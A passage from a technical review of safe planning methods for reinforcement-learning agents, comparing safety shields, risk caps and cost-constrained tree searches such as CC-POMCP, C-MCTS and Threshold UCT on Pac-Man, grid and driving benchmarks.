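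In 300,000 ten-step runs of a simulated robot that moved at random among fifteen obstacles, the method never accepted an unsafe action. When the robot had to return to within 0.075 units of its previous state, the method wrongly rejected about 264,000 safe actions. Doubling this tolerance reduced the number to about 28,000, but a looser tolerance also makes the method more likely to accept an unsafe action.

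Backup plans are harder to find in Pac-Man. With several ghosts, there may be no region where Pac-Man is safe forever, and because the ghosts move at random, he cannot count on restoring an earlier game state. Pflueger and Everett's method also assumes that each action has a single known result.

### A network in place of the slow check

Another substitute is the neural network that Chakraborty and colleagues trained to approximate the eight-step safety score. Alongside the win rates given earlier, the table shows the time per move, taken from Chakraborty's thesis, and the number of steps per loss, calculated from the average scores and the number of losses.

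| Selection rule | Seconds per move | Games won | Steps per loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 55% | About 220 |
| Exact score at the root | 17.4 | 90% | About 1,520 |
| Network at the root | 9.6 | 71% | About 390 |
| Network at every node | 9.8 | 87% | About 790 |

Using the network at every node takes only 0.8 seconds longer per move than using no selection rule, compared with 8.4 seconds for the exact score at the root. The exact score appears about twice as safe per step, but these two versions lost only 9 and 13 games, so the difference could be chance.

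The network's quality depended heavily on its training positions. Chakraborty and colleagues let the current network play 4,000 games per round, compared its scores with the exact scores for the positions it reached, and added every position with an error above 0.2 to the training data. They then retrained the network and repeated the process. A player that followed only the network's scores survived 300 steps in 9% of games after the first round and 58% after the fifth. With a network trained on the same total number of randomly generated positions, 226,000, the survival rate was only 18%. Random positions apparently contain too few of the close calls that decide a game.

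They also trained a network to imitate the complete search, including its safety rule. This network chose moves almost instantly and won 64% of games, compared with 55% for a real search without a selection rule. In Frozen Lake, where Storm can compute the best strategy, the exact strategy won 93% of games and its imitation 81%. A real search with a horizon of 30 won 77% and its imitation 69%. Imitation clearly lowered the win rate in both cases, but the copy of the exact strategy still beat the real search.

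A network could also replace a longer lookahead. If it were trained to imitate a twenty-step score, it would still take about 3 milliseconds per call, because its running time doesn't depend on how many steps the score covers. The extra computation would go into training, which needs exact scores for a very large number of positions. Chakraborty and colleagues did not try horizons longer than eight steps.

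## Can the probability of disaster be capped one move at a time?

The checks so far aim for certainty, which can be impossible with several ghosts. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* that the probability of breaking a safety rule over an unlimited future is often one. If every stretch of 100 steps carries at least some fixed risk of capture, however small, Pac-Man will eventually be caught in an endless game.

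Even where safety can be guaranteed, the guarantee can rule out almost everything an agent would do. Heck and colleagues tested a classical shield on a small slippery grid with a pit. The shield allowed only 2% of the choices of an agent that pursued rewards and ignored safety, although this agent would have fallen into the pit just 12.5% of the time without a shield. A designer who accepts a 10% risk would want a looser rule, and the simplest one allows each action a small risk, such as 1%.

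### How small risks add up

Suppose a program plans eight steps, carries out the whole plan and only then plans again. A game of 300 steps then takes 37.5 plans. If each plan has a 1% risk of disaster, the program gets through the whole game safely with probability 0.99^37.5, or about 69%, so the risk over the game is about 31%.

A receding-horizon program plans again after every move, which makes the cap much weaker. The eight-step check adds the risk of the next move to the risk of the safest play afterwards, but the program doesn't have to play safely afterwards. It can take another 1% risk on every later move. Over 300 moves, these risks add up to a bound of 300%, which is above 100% and so doesn't limit the risk. Multiplying the survival probabilities instead gives a 95% chance of disaster. An agent can run that risk if every step offers a choice between a safe action and a slightly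 more rewarding one with a 1% chance of an immediate crash.

| Cap on each check | Total risk over 300 steps, separate eight-step windows | Total risk over 300 steps, new plan at every move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Up to 4% | Up to 26% |
| 1% | Up to 31% | Up to 95% |
| 10% | Up to 98% | Almost 100% |

Equal caps would have to limit each move to about a one in 30,000 chance of disaster to keep the total risk below 1%. A fixed cap can also leave the agent with no allowed action, because every move may exceed it when the ghosts are close.

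### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen and colleagues avoid this last problem by comparing actions with each other. Let r(a) be the probability of reaching a bad state if the agent takes action a and then plays as safely as possible. Their shield keeps the actions with

δ · r(a) ≤ the lowest r of any action in the same state,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. The safest action always passes.

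The safety score that Chakraborty and colleagues used in Pac-Man also compares actions, but by their chances of survival instead of their risks. The two comparisons differ most when a completely safe action is available.

| Risk of the safest action | Highest risk allowed at δ = 0.5 | Highest risk allowed at 90% of the best survival chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 1% | 2% | 10.9% |
| 10% | 20% | 19% |
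| 40% | 80% | 46% |

Neither rule sets an absolute limit on risk. Keeping every action within 90% of the safest lets the search take a 10% risk at every move, even when a risk-free move is available. The Pac-Man program that used this threshold at every node still won 87 of 100 games, presumably because the rewards steered it away from most of the risks the rule permitted. Allowing only the safest action doesn't set a limit either, since the survival rate in the experiment without search was only 70%.

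An example from Heck and colleagues shows how the total risk can exceed the accepted level even when each action passes both kinds of cap. An agent makes two successive choices, each between a safe action and one with a 10% chance of immediate disaster, and then faces an unavoidable 10% risk. Suppose the designer accepts a total risk of 20%. The first risky action passes because its risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% if the agent plays safely afterwards. The second passes by the same calculation. Both also pass the relative test with δ = 0.5. An agent that takes both has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

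Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a run of bad choices can break the safety rule with high probability. They mention a stricter test, which caps the risk assuming the agent makes the worst possible choices after the current action. This test gives a guarantee, but in Pac-Man it would reject nearly every move. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that the relative shield has no formal guarantee and may violate safety in practice.

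The relative shield can still be useful. Jansen and colleagues applied it with a ten-step horizon to a program that learned Pac-Man over 300 games. With one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%, and with two ghosts on a larger grid, from 4% to 40%. With three ghosts, it raised the share only from 1% to 7%. With four, the program won no games with or without the shield, although the shield raised its average score from −129 to 340. They explain that ten steps are too few to keep Pac-Man from being encircled.

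The way they calculated the risk may have contributed. To save time, they computed the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results as if the captures were independent. When two ghosts close in from both ends of a corridor, Pac-Man could escape either one on its own by running to the other end. Each separate risk is therefore zero, so the combined risk is also calculated as zero even though he is trapped.

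### Caps that share one budget

Capping the risk of each move can limit the total risk of disaster if each cap covers all the risk that remains and the caps add up to a small enough number. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) gives the agent a backup strategy that plays only for safety. On move t, the agent may take its preferred action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup strategy until the end is below a cap ε_t. Otherwise it takes the backup action. The paper's theorem limits the total risk to ε if the caps add up to ε.

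Disasters can be grouped by the move on which the last preferred action passed. After that move, the agent follows the backup strategy to the end, so the disasters grouped under move t have a total probability of at most ε_t. If each of 300 moves has a cap of 0.01%, these probabilities add up to at most 3%.

This leaves out games in which no preferred action ever passes, where the risk is that of following the backup strategy from the start. The theorem allows this initial risk to be almost as large as ε without deducting it from the caps, so the total can exceed ε. Suppose ε is 3%, split into two caps of 1.5%. On the first move, every action has a 2.9% risk, so the agent takes the backup action. On the second move, a completely safe action is available, but a preferred action with a 1.4% risk passes and the agent takes it. The total risk is about 4.3%. The guarantee holds if the caps and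 the backup strategy's initial risk add up to no more than ε.

Goodall and Belardinelli describe equal caps as typically too conservative. If Pac-Man faces an unavoidable 1% danger at step 200, every earlier action has a remaining risk of at least 1% and fails a cap of 0.01%. The agent must then follow the backup strategy for 200 steps because each check counts the same danger again. For games without a fixed end, they suggest caps inversely proportional to the square of the move number. The first move is then allowed about 61% of the total risk and the hundredth about 0.006%.

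### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

A better formula for the caps cannot remove this conflict altogether. Heck and colleagues consider two properties that a designer would like a shield to have:

- Whatever strategy the agent follows, the shield keeps its total risk within the cap.
- If a strategy already stays within the cap, the shield never changes any of its choices.

A classical shield has both properties when the cap is zero. Heck and colleagues prove that for every cap strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield has both.

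Their example, retold with rooms and doors, caps the probability of disaster at one half. Chance sends the agent to room A or room B with equal probability. Each room has a safe door and a fatal door, so the agent has four fixed strategies.

| Door in room A | Door in room B | Total risk | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0% | Yes |
| Fatal | Safe | 50% | Yes |
| Safe | Fatal | 50% | Yes |
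| Fatal | Fatal | 100% | No |

Suppose the agent is in room A and picks the fatal door. A fully permissive shield must allow this, because blocking it would interfere with the second strategy, which is within the cap. Now suppose the agent had landed in room B instead and picked the fatal door there. The shield must block that choice, because otherwise the fourth strategy would get through with a risk of 100%. But this also blocks the third strategy, which is within the cap. The shield therefore cannot both enforce the cap and allow every strategy within it.

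The total risk depends on what the agent would do in both rooms, but each run passes through only one. In room B, the third and fourth strategies have the same history and the same proposed action, so a longer memory or a faster computer would not help to distinguish them.

The same argument works for other caps if the example is changed slightly. For a cap of 10%, let the agent reach the two rooms only 20% of the time and be safe otherwise. For a cap of 80%, let it meet disaster immediately 60% of the time and reach the rooms the other 40%. The conflict disappears with a cap of zero because an acceptable strategy must avoid the fatal door in both rooms, so the shield can check each room separately.

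### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Since no shield can have both properties in every MDP, Heck and colleagues define one shield for each. The optimistic shield calculates as if the agent would play as safely as possible on every path it did not take. Let V(s) be the lowest achievable risk from state s, Q(s,a) the risk of taking action a and playing as safely as possible afterwards, and ν the cap. At each step, the shield keeps a running total of the extra risk that the agent has taken:

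the sum over the steps so far of Pr(path up to s_k) · [Q(s_k,a_k) − V(s_k)].

The agent may choose freely as long as this sum is at most ν − V(s₀). If its next choice would push the sum above that limit, the shield restricts it to the safest actions.

In room A, the fatal door adds 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5 to the risk, which is exactly the limit, so the optimistic shield allows it. The same holds in room B, so the shield allows an agent to take the fatal door every time, for a total risk of 100%. The shield never interferes with a strategy that is within the cap. For safety, it guarantees only that the choices on each single path match those of some strategy within the cap.

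The pessimistic shield calculates risk as if the agent would take the most dangerous actions on every other path. It adds up how much safer the agent has been than the worst possible strategy, and allows a risky choice only once this margin is large enough to bring the total risk within the cap. In the two rooms, it blocks both fatal doors, so the total risk is 0%, although the designer would have accepted 50%. The shield keeps every agent within the cap, and it blocks a choice only if some strategy that exceeds the cap would have made the same choices up to and including that one.

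Both do better in the earlier example with two choices in a row and a cap of 20%. The table shows the results for an agent that always prefers the risky action.

| Method | First risky action | Second risky action | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cap on each action | Allowed | Allowed | 27.1% |
| Optimistic shield | Allowed | Blocked | 19% |
| Pessimistic shield | Blocked | Allowed | 19% |

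Here the agent survives on only one path, so the running total includes all the risk it has taken. The optimistic shield fails when random outcomes can lead to several surviving paths, because it applies the full allowance to each of them.

### Saturated shields

A shield between these two, which Heck and colleagues call saturated, keeps the agent within the cap and still uses the whole allowance. In the two-room example, it could permit the fatal door in room A and forbid it in room B, or the reverse. Either way the risk is at most 50%, and permitting any further strategy would break the cap.

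They prove that a saturated shield always exists, but there are usually many, and the choice among them can affect the reward. If the fatal door earns 10 points in room A and 100 in room B, an agent whose shield permits it only in room A earns 45 fewer points on average than one whose shield permits it only in room B.

Heck and colleagues have no general algorithm for computing a saturated shield, so they work towards one gradually. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through a log of the agent's choices, each with the history that led to it. For each choice, the program calculates the highest total risk of any strategy that the shield would permit if it also allowed that choice. If this risk is within the cap, the shield allows the choice permanently. The order of the log matters because early choices can use up the risk allowance that later, more useful ones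 would need.

Another version builds the shield during play. It blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, and determines after the game whether to allow it in later games. The delay is necessary. Suppose the shield instead updated immediately and began each game from the same initial version. In room A, the agent would propose the fatal door, and the shield would allow it because the calculated total risk would be 50%. The same would happen in room B. Each decision is correct for the shield at that moment, but together they allow a strategy with a risk of 100%.

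### Risk and freedom in experiments

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four problems: the grid with the pit, two drone delivery tasks, and a power-management problem in which a device serves requests until its battery runs out. The table gives results for agents that pursued rewards and ignored safety. Each entry shows the risk of reaching a bad state, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

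| Shield | Power management, cap 5% | Small drone grid, cap 5% | Large drone grid, cap 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9%, all | 24.0%, all | 91.2%, all |
| Classical | 0%, 77% | 0%, 21% | 0%, 16% |
| Relative | 47.9%, all | 0.1%, 21% | 13.9%, 92% |
| Optimistic | 16.1%, all | 23.4%, 81% | 58.6%, 97% |
| Pessimistic | 0%, 77% | 0%, 21% | 0%, 16% |
| Built from a log | 5.0%, 85% | 5.0%, 26% | 20.0%, 74% |
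| Built during play | 4.7%, 84% | 4.9%, 25% | 19.7%, 73% |

The relative shield in the table limits the difference from the lowest risk. The version that limits the ratio gave the same results as the classical shield, because every test problem has a strategy with zero risk and any multiple of zero is zero.

The pessimistic shield gained almost nothing over the classical one. The two constructed shields used nearly all of the permitted risk, but the freedom this gave the agent varied widely. The share of allowed choices rose from 16% to more than 70% on the large drone grid, but by only about five percentage points on the small one. The relative shield did best on the large grid, where it happened to stay within the cap and allowed 92% of choices. In power management, it never intervened and left the agent with almost ten times the permitted risk.

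The figures for the optimistic shield probably understate its risk. Heck and colleagues estimated the risks for the optimistic shield, the pessimistic shield and the shield built during play from simulated games of 50 steps, but calculated the other risks exactly and without a time limit. In power management, the optimistic shield allowed almost every choice, so the gap between 16.1% and 47.9% must come mainly from the shorter games.

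Constructed shields need the same histories to recur in the logged data. For an agent that moved at random on the small drone grid, even the shield built from a million logged steps allowed no more choices than the classical shield. A simpler shield that used only the current state allowed 81% of choices there, instead of 72%, when the probability of disaster was capped at 20%. On the large drone grid with the reward-seeking agent, however, ignoring the history lowered the share of allowed choices to 16%, the same as under the classical shield.

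### What carries over to tree search

An MCTS selection rule that evaluates each node separately has the same restriction as a shield, because each node represents a single path from the root. More iterations do not correct this. If the optimistic test prunes the tree, the search converges to the best remaining strategy. In the two-room example, that strategy has a 100% risk whenever the fatal doors have the higher average reward.

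In Pac-Man, the optimistic test would become almost meaningless after one move. The four random ghosts have 81 equally likely replies at an open crossing, so each path has a probability of about 1.2%. Even a second move that is certain to be fatal adds only 1.2 percentage points to the running total on its path. With a cap of 5% and no unavoidable risk at the start, the test would let Pac-Man walk into a ghost on all 81 paths. Shields built from logs would instead be too strict. They would rarely come to allow anything beyond the safest moves, because the same history almost never occurs twice.

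Unlike a shield that receives only the agent's current choice and its history, a tree search can divide the allowance between the two rooms in advance, because both are in the tree before one is picked at random. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues relies on such a division. Each state has a number q, the risk that the agent may still take. With each action, the agent must specify a new allowance for every possible next state. Their average, weighted by the states' probabilities, must not exceed q, and no allowance may be lower than the lowest risk achievable from its state.

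With q = 50% before the two rooms, the agent can assign 100% to room A and 0% to room B, the reverse, or 50% to each. If it assigns 100% to room A, it may take the fatal door there but not in room B. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every strategy under this shield stays within the cap, and that the best reward achievable under the shield is close to the best achievable within the cap. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the agent must commit in advance to a risk for each room, including the one it will not enter.

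The drawback is that the agent has many more options to choose from at every move. In Pac-Man, it could have to choose 81 allowances along with each action. Goodall and Belardinelli report that their simpler method earned more reward than this shield in all four problems on which they compared the two, and they attribute the difference to the size of the shield's action space.

The program must also keep to this division of the risk allowance after the move. If it reaches room A and then adds room B's share to room A's because room B is no longer possible, it makes the same error as the shield that updates itself immediately. If it starts every new search with a fresh 1%, the total risk of disaster can grow to 95% over 300 moves. Each new search therefore has to start with the allowance that the previous search assigned to the state the agent has reached.

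## Can the search itself keep to a total risk budget?

The expert can state what counts as a cost and how much of it is acceptable on average, instead of forbidding actions one at a time. The search then looks for the highest reward within that limit.

### A cost and a limit

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP). It is an ordinary MDP in which every step has a cost c as well as a reward r. Over T steps, the task is to

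maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1}] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{T−1}] ≤ Δ,

where E is the average over all random outcomes and Δ is the limit.

If the only cost is 1 for a disaster that ends the game, the expected cost equals the probability of disaster, so Δ = 0.01 caps that probability at 1%. If costs can recur within a game, the same expected cost can come from frequent small totals or rare large ones. For example, a limit of 0.1 collisions per game allows one collision in one game out of ten, or ten collisions in one game out of a hundred.

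### Why the best strategy may toss a coin

Suppose a careful action is worth 2 points and has no risk, while a bold action is worth 10 points on average and causes a disaster 20% of the time. The limit on the chance of disaster is 10%.

| Strategy | Average points | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 2 | 0% |
| Always bold | 10 | 20% |
| Toss a fair coin | 6 | 10% |

An agent that must settle on one action has to choose the careful one to stay within the risk limit. Tossing a coin to choose between the careful and bold actions triples its points and keeps its average risk within the limit, but the agent takes a 20% risk whenever the coin picks the bold action.

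Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, tested their search on a small problem in which every deterministic strategy either breaks the limit or earns less than the best randomised strategy. Their search converged to that randomised strategy. They also note that with K limits, an optimal strategy never has to randomise more than K times.

### What remains after each move

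After every real move, the program has to work out how much of the limit is left. Without discounting, the new allowances must satisfy

old allowance ≥ the average, over all possible outcomes, of (immediate cost + new allowance).

Suppose the limit is 10% and the chosen action has a 4% chance of causing an immediate disaster. The remaining 6 percentage points are available on the 96% of paths that survive, so the new allowance is 0.06/0.96 = 6.25%. A program that keeps the full 10% because no disaster occurred has a total risk of 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.10 = 13.6%, and it repeats the error on every move. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a fifty-fifty gamble that has a cost of C if the agent loses. The gamble adds at least C/2 to the expected cost even when the agent wins.

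The allowance must also depend on which state the agent reaches by chance. In one of their examples, the limit is 0.5 and an action leads with equal probability to two states. In one state, a cost of 1 is unavoidable, which uses up the whole limit, so the agent should accept no cost in the other. The search by Lee and colleagues keeps an allowance of 0.5 in both states, so the agent accepts an expected cost of 0.5 in the second state and the total expected cost is 0.75. Lee and colleagues describe an update that would avoid this error by taking the new allowance from the branch the agent has reached, but their pseudocode uses a formula that does not depend on the outcome.

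Even a correct update permits some odd plans. In the earlier example with two rooms and a 50% limit, suppose the fatal door earns 10 points in room A and 100 in room B. The best plan is to take the fatal door only in room B, for an average of 50 points. An agent in room B is then certain to die, even though it could take a safe door. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) rules out such plans by limiting the expected cost after every history, not only at the start. With a 50% limit in each room, the agent would take the fatal door half the time in either room and average 27.5 points.

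### A penalty that adjusts itself

Lee and colleagues call their algorithm cost-constrained POMCP, or CC-POMCP. It extends POMCP, a tree search for problems in which the agent cannot see the whole state, and it also works when the agent can. It turns the limit into a penalty weight λ and adjusts λ during the search:

- The program starts with a random λ and stores an average reward and an average cost for every action at every node.
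- In each iteration, it selects actions by the UCT formula, with (average reward − λ × average cost) in place of the average reward.
- After the iteration, it looks at the average cost of the action that now seems best at the root. If this is above the limit, λ rises. If it is below, λ falls.
- When time runs out, the program mixes the actions that are almost tied for best, in proportions that bring the expected cost to the limit.

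In the coin-toss example, the bold action scores 10 − 0.2λ and the careful one scores 2, so they tie at λ = 40. When λ is below 40, the bold action scores higher, but its risk of 0.2 exceeds the limit of 0.1, so λ rises. When λ is above 40, the careful action scores higher and λ falls. The search therefore settles near 40 and tosses a fair coin to choose between the two actions. The expert doesn't have to set the 40-point penalty for a disaster, because it follows from the limit.

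Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on Rocksample, in which a rover crosses a grid, tests rocks with an unreliable sensor and collects the good ones. Each test or poor move had a cost of 1, and the limit on total cost was 1. On grids with up to 7.4 million states, the algorithm's average cost stayed between 0.09 and 0.79. The baseline was a plain search that bars every action whose sampled average cost exceeds the limit, instead of penalising it. Its costs were between 12.7 and 16.3, because a few noisy early samples put nearly every action over the limit, and the baseline moved at random when it had no actions left.

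They also tested a piece of expert advice, "stay near the centre", in the video game Pong. The penalty is 0 when the paddle is in the middle and 1 or 2 per step when it is further out.

| Cost limit | Average cost | Average score, agent to opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (no restriction) | 133.0 | 21.0 to 0.0 |
| 100 | 99.9 | 20.7 to 1.4 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 20.7 to 2.8 |
| 30 | 30.4 | 13.2 to 13.2 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 2.2 to 20.1 |

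The advice hardly affects the score at limits of 50 or higher. At a limit of 20, the agent loses almost every point and still exceeds the limit.

The method's weakness is that it uses only one λ at a time. The search explores overly cautious strategies while λ is too high and overly risky ones while it is too low. Kurečka and colleagues attribute CC-POMCP's low rewards in their experiments to the slow convergence of λ.

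### A trained critic that prunes the tree

*C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) trains its cost estimator before deployment. This estimator, called a safety critic, is a group of neural networks that predict the expected future cost of an action. The training data come from an accurate but slow simulator, in which the agent plays with many penalty weights. Varying the weights produces many situations close to the cost limit, where the choice of action decides whether the agent exceeds it. Training continues until the agent's average cost in the simulator is acceptable.

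During the search, which uses a faster and cruder model, the program consults the critic whenever it expands a node. It prunes an action if

cost so far on this path + predicted future cost > limit.

This stage needs no penalty weight. The sum counts only costs that have occurred, so a risky action that incurred no cost adds nothing to it. Whether the average stays within the limit depends on how well the critic has learned what the agent will do later.

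When the critic's networks disagree, which suggests that the situation is unlike the training data, the program ignores their prediction and keeps the action. This gives the search more freedom but less protection against unsafe actions. When Parthasarathy and colleagues set a strict threshold for disagreement, the program discarded most predictions and the agent exceeded its limit. With a looser threshold, the agent stayed within the limit.

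Pruning saves a great deal of search. The table compares C-MCTS with CC-POMCP on Parthasarathy and colleagues' version of Rocksample.

| Grid, rocks | CC-POMCP: iterations | Reward | C-MCTS: iterations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5, 7 | 1,048,576 | 13.7 | 1,024 | 13.9 |
| 7 by 7, 8 | 1,048,576 | 9.8 | 1,024 | 11.0 |
| 11 by 11, 11 | 1,048,576 | 5.3 | 1,024 | 7.1 |

C-MCTS needed about a thousandth of the iterations, but each one includes calls to the critic, and the count excludes training. Parthasarathy and colleagues did not compare running times because one program was in Python and the other in C++.

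*ConstrainedZero* (2024) also replaces sampled costs with a network, but its network predicts the probability of failure directly.

### A trade-off curve at every node

Threshold UCT, the algorithm of Kurečka and colleagues, stores a curve at each node that gives the best known reward for every level of expected cost, instead of looking for a single exchange rate between reward and cost. The curve is made of straight segments, so the program needs to store only its corners.

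In the coin-toss example, the corners are (cost 0, reward 2) and (cost 0.2, reward 10). The points between them are mixtures of the two actions, and at a cost of 0.1 the curve gives 6. The program builds such curves from the bottom of the tree upwards:

- For one action, it combines the curves of all possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and adds the immediate cost and reward.
- For a node, it pools the curves of all actions and drops every point that a mixture of others can match or beat.

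To choose an action, the program finds the corners of the curve just below and just above its current allowance and picks randomly between their actions, with probabilities that make the expected cost equal the allowance. If the whole curve lies above the allowance, it takes the action with the lowest expected cost. If the whole curve lies within the allowance, it takes the action with the highest reward. The search selects actions the same way, but with a bonus that lowers the estimated cost and raises the estimated reward of rarely tried actions.

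The search can also use the curves to divide the allowance between the rooms. With a limit of 25% before the agent enters either room, the best point on the combined curve gives room B an allowance of 50% and room A none, because the reward for the fatal door is ten times as large in room B. The next search starts with the allowance for whichever room the agent enters.

Kurečka and colleagues compared the algorithms on small and large grids with gold and traps, and on a map of Manhattan where a driver accepts or declines maintenance jobs and incurs a cost for being late. In "Avoid", a trap can end the run, while in "SoftAvoid" it only adds a cost. They ran each configuration 300 times. The table gives the share of configurations that met the limit with the longest thinking time. A configuration passes the strict test if its measured average cost was within the limit, and the lenient test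 if, with statistical confidence, its true average cost is no more than 0.05 above the limit.

| Task | CC-POMCP, strict | CC-POMCP, lenient | Threshold UCT, strict | Threshold UCT, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid, small | 59% | 64% | 78% | 87% |
| Avoid, large | 77% | 94% | 76% | 94% |
| SoftAvoid, small | 92% | 97% | 96% | 99% |
| SoftAvoid, large | 91% | 100% | 81% | 100% |
| Manhattan | 94% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

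Threshold UCT is designed to use all the risk it is allowed, so small errors easily push its average over the limit. This explains much of the gap between its two columns. But 0.05 is a generous margin when most limits above zero were between 0.15 and 0.3.

CC-POMCP did better on the strict test in Manhattan because it declined almost every job, and it sometimes earned only a tenth as much as Threshold UCT. An older method, RAMCP, ignores cost during the search and considers it only when picking the final action. It met the strict limit in 25% of the Manhattan configurations.

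Curves take time to update. On the large Avoid grids, Threshold UCT managed about 1,000 simulations per decision, against 2,600 for CC-POMCP.

### Limiting the worst outcomes

A limit on the average cost treats a cost of 1 in every game the same as a cost of 10 in every tenth game. Zhang and colleagues instead limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. Over the worst 10%, the CVaR is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second. If the only cost is 1 for a disaster, this CVaR is ten times the probability of disaster, up to a maximum of 1. A limit of 0.2 is then the same as a 2% cap on that probability, so CVaR adds something to a probability cap only when costs vary in size.

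CVaR-MCTS works much like CC-POMCP, but its adjustable penalty applies to the estimated CVaR instead of the average cost. A second version, W-MCTS, adds to the estimate a safety margin that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to a node.

Zhang and colleagues give guarantees for a finite number of samples, under the assumption that the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1. For CVaR-MCTS with one limit, the true CVaR exceeds the limit by at most ε with probability 1 − δ once every internal node has

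N ≥ 4 · ln(2/δ) / ((1 − α)² · ε²)

visits, provided the estimated CVaR is within the limit. Here 1 − α is the share of worst outcomes. For the worst 10%, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that is about 148,000 visits to every node. The 2020 Pac-Man program had 100 iterations in total.

The proof wrongly treats the number of sampled games and the length of a game as the same quantity. A standard inequality repairs the proof for independent games whose total costs are scaled to between 0 and 1, and about 18,400 samples are enough. But Trinh and colleagues point out that CVaR guarantees for bandit problems with fixed payout distributions don't carry over directly to tree search, where those distributions change.

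The guarantee for W-MCTS depends on a constant ε₀ that sets the size of the margin. The failure probability is at most 2 · e^(−2ε₀²), plus a term that vanishes with more search. With ε₀ = 1, the first term is 27%, however long the program searches. Reducing it to 1% requires ε₀ = 1.63, which makes the margin for the worst 10% equal to 16.3/√N after N visits. After 100 visits the margin is 1.63, more than the whole range of a cost between 0 and 1. It falls to 0.1 only after about 26,500 visits.

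In the main experiments, a simulated car drove for 20 steps in four kinds of traffic. These are the results for the highway, averaged over 30 runs.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MCTS | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| C-MCTS | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| CVaR-MCTS | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| W-MCTS | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Both new methods clearly reduced the worst costs, and results were similar in the other three kinds of traffic. It is less clear whether the methods kept to the limit of 4 in total, or 0.2 per step. Both exceeded it if the CVaR figures are costs per step, but if the figures are totals, even plain MCTS was far below it.

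The experiments also give little evidence of how much reward a search loses by being safer. Average reward and average cost add up to between 0.98 and 1.00 for every method in every kind of traffic, so cost was always close to one minus reward. A search that maximised this reward well would therefore also have been the safest.

Other tail-risk searches drop the limit and change what the search maximises. Trinh and colleagues apply the CVaR at every step instead of once to the total, which allows a recursion like Bellman's. If each of two steps has a 10% chance of a cost of 1, the worst 10% of complete games have an average cost of 1.1, but the stepwise measure gives 2 because it counts the bad outcome at both steps. When the share of worst outcomes being averaged is smaller than the probability of any single outcome, the stepwise measure depends only on the worst case, as the quantifier test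 does. In Pac-Man with four random ghosts at an open crossing, each reply has a probability of 1.2%, so a share of 1% is small enough.

*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* uses a different measure, (1/β) · ln E[e^(βZ)], where Z is the total cost and a larger β gives more weight to bad outcomes. This measure can be split into steps without this extra pessimism. In a simulated grocery-packing task, raising β from 1 to 25 reduced accidents from 40 to 7 in 500 runs. The expert still can't state an acceptable number of accidents and has to find a suitable β by trial.

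### Which promises hold when the search stops early

A hard rule has a clear advantage over all these methods because its quantifier test checks the model instead of the samples. An action that passes is therefore safe for the next step even if the search stops after one iteration, and more iterations improve only the reward.

How reliably a search can keep to a risk budget depends on how accurately it estimates the risk of each action. Estimating a 1% risk of disaster to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 samples per action, but the 2020 Pac-Man program could take only about 25 for each move at a crossing.

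The theorem for CC-POMCP applies only as the number of iterations goes to infinity. In that limit, λ either moves in the right direction or is already close to its best value. This result depends on cost estimates converging at the (ln n)/n rate from the original UCT analysis, a rate that remains unproven.

The theorem for Threshold UCT is sounder. If some strategy meets the limit Δ, then for any ε > 0, some number of iterations per move keeps the expected cost at or below Δ + ε. The proof requires only that the search keeps revisiting every possible history, so it doesn't depend on the disputed rate. But the theorem doesn't give the number of iterations, and even ten steps of Pac-Man at open crossings have about 10²⁵ histories to revisit. It also guarantees nothing about the reward.

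Parthasarathy and colleagues sketch an argument that repeated training in C-MCTS eventually produces a critic that keeps the agent within its cost limit. They assume that once the agent incurs a cost the critic underestimated, retraining corrects the error permanently. In practice, the evidence for safety is the average cost measured in the simulator before deployment.

### Costs beyond the horizon

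CC-POMCP stops each simulation at a maximum depth and counts all later costs as zero. In the earlier corridor, where the agent crashes on its fifth step, a search of depth 4 gives "short" an expected cost of 0, so even a limit of zero allows it, as a rule with a short horizon does. CVaR-MCTS has the same problem because its limit covers only the next H steps.

Discounting also hides distant costs. Lee and colleagues and Parthasarathy and colleagues both multiply a cost t steps ahead by γ^t. With γ = 0.95, a crash that is certain to happen 50 steps ahead counts as only 0.077, so a limit of 0.1 permits it. The later updates don't correct this, because they divide the limit by γ after every step, so it grows as fast as the crash's discounted cost. Ten steps before the crash, that cost is 0.60, but the limit has grown to 0.78.

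Threshold UCT plans to a fixed end (100 or 200 steps away in the experiments), so in principle its budget covers the whole game. However, the program gives each new node an extra zero-cost, zero-reward point on its curve, in case the simulation missed a safe continuation. In the corridor, a new node in cell 2 would get this point even though the crash is certain. The error disappears only when the tree itself reaches the crash. With the 387 simulations per move that Threshold UCT managed in Manhattan, a tree with many random outcomes stays shallow.

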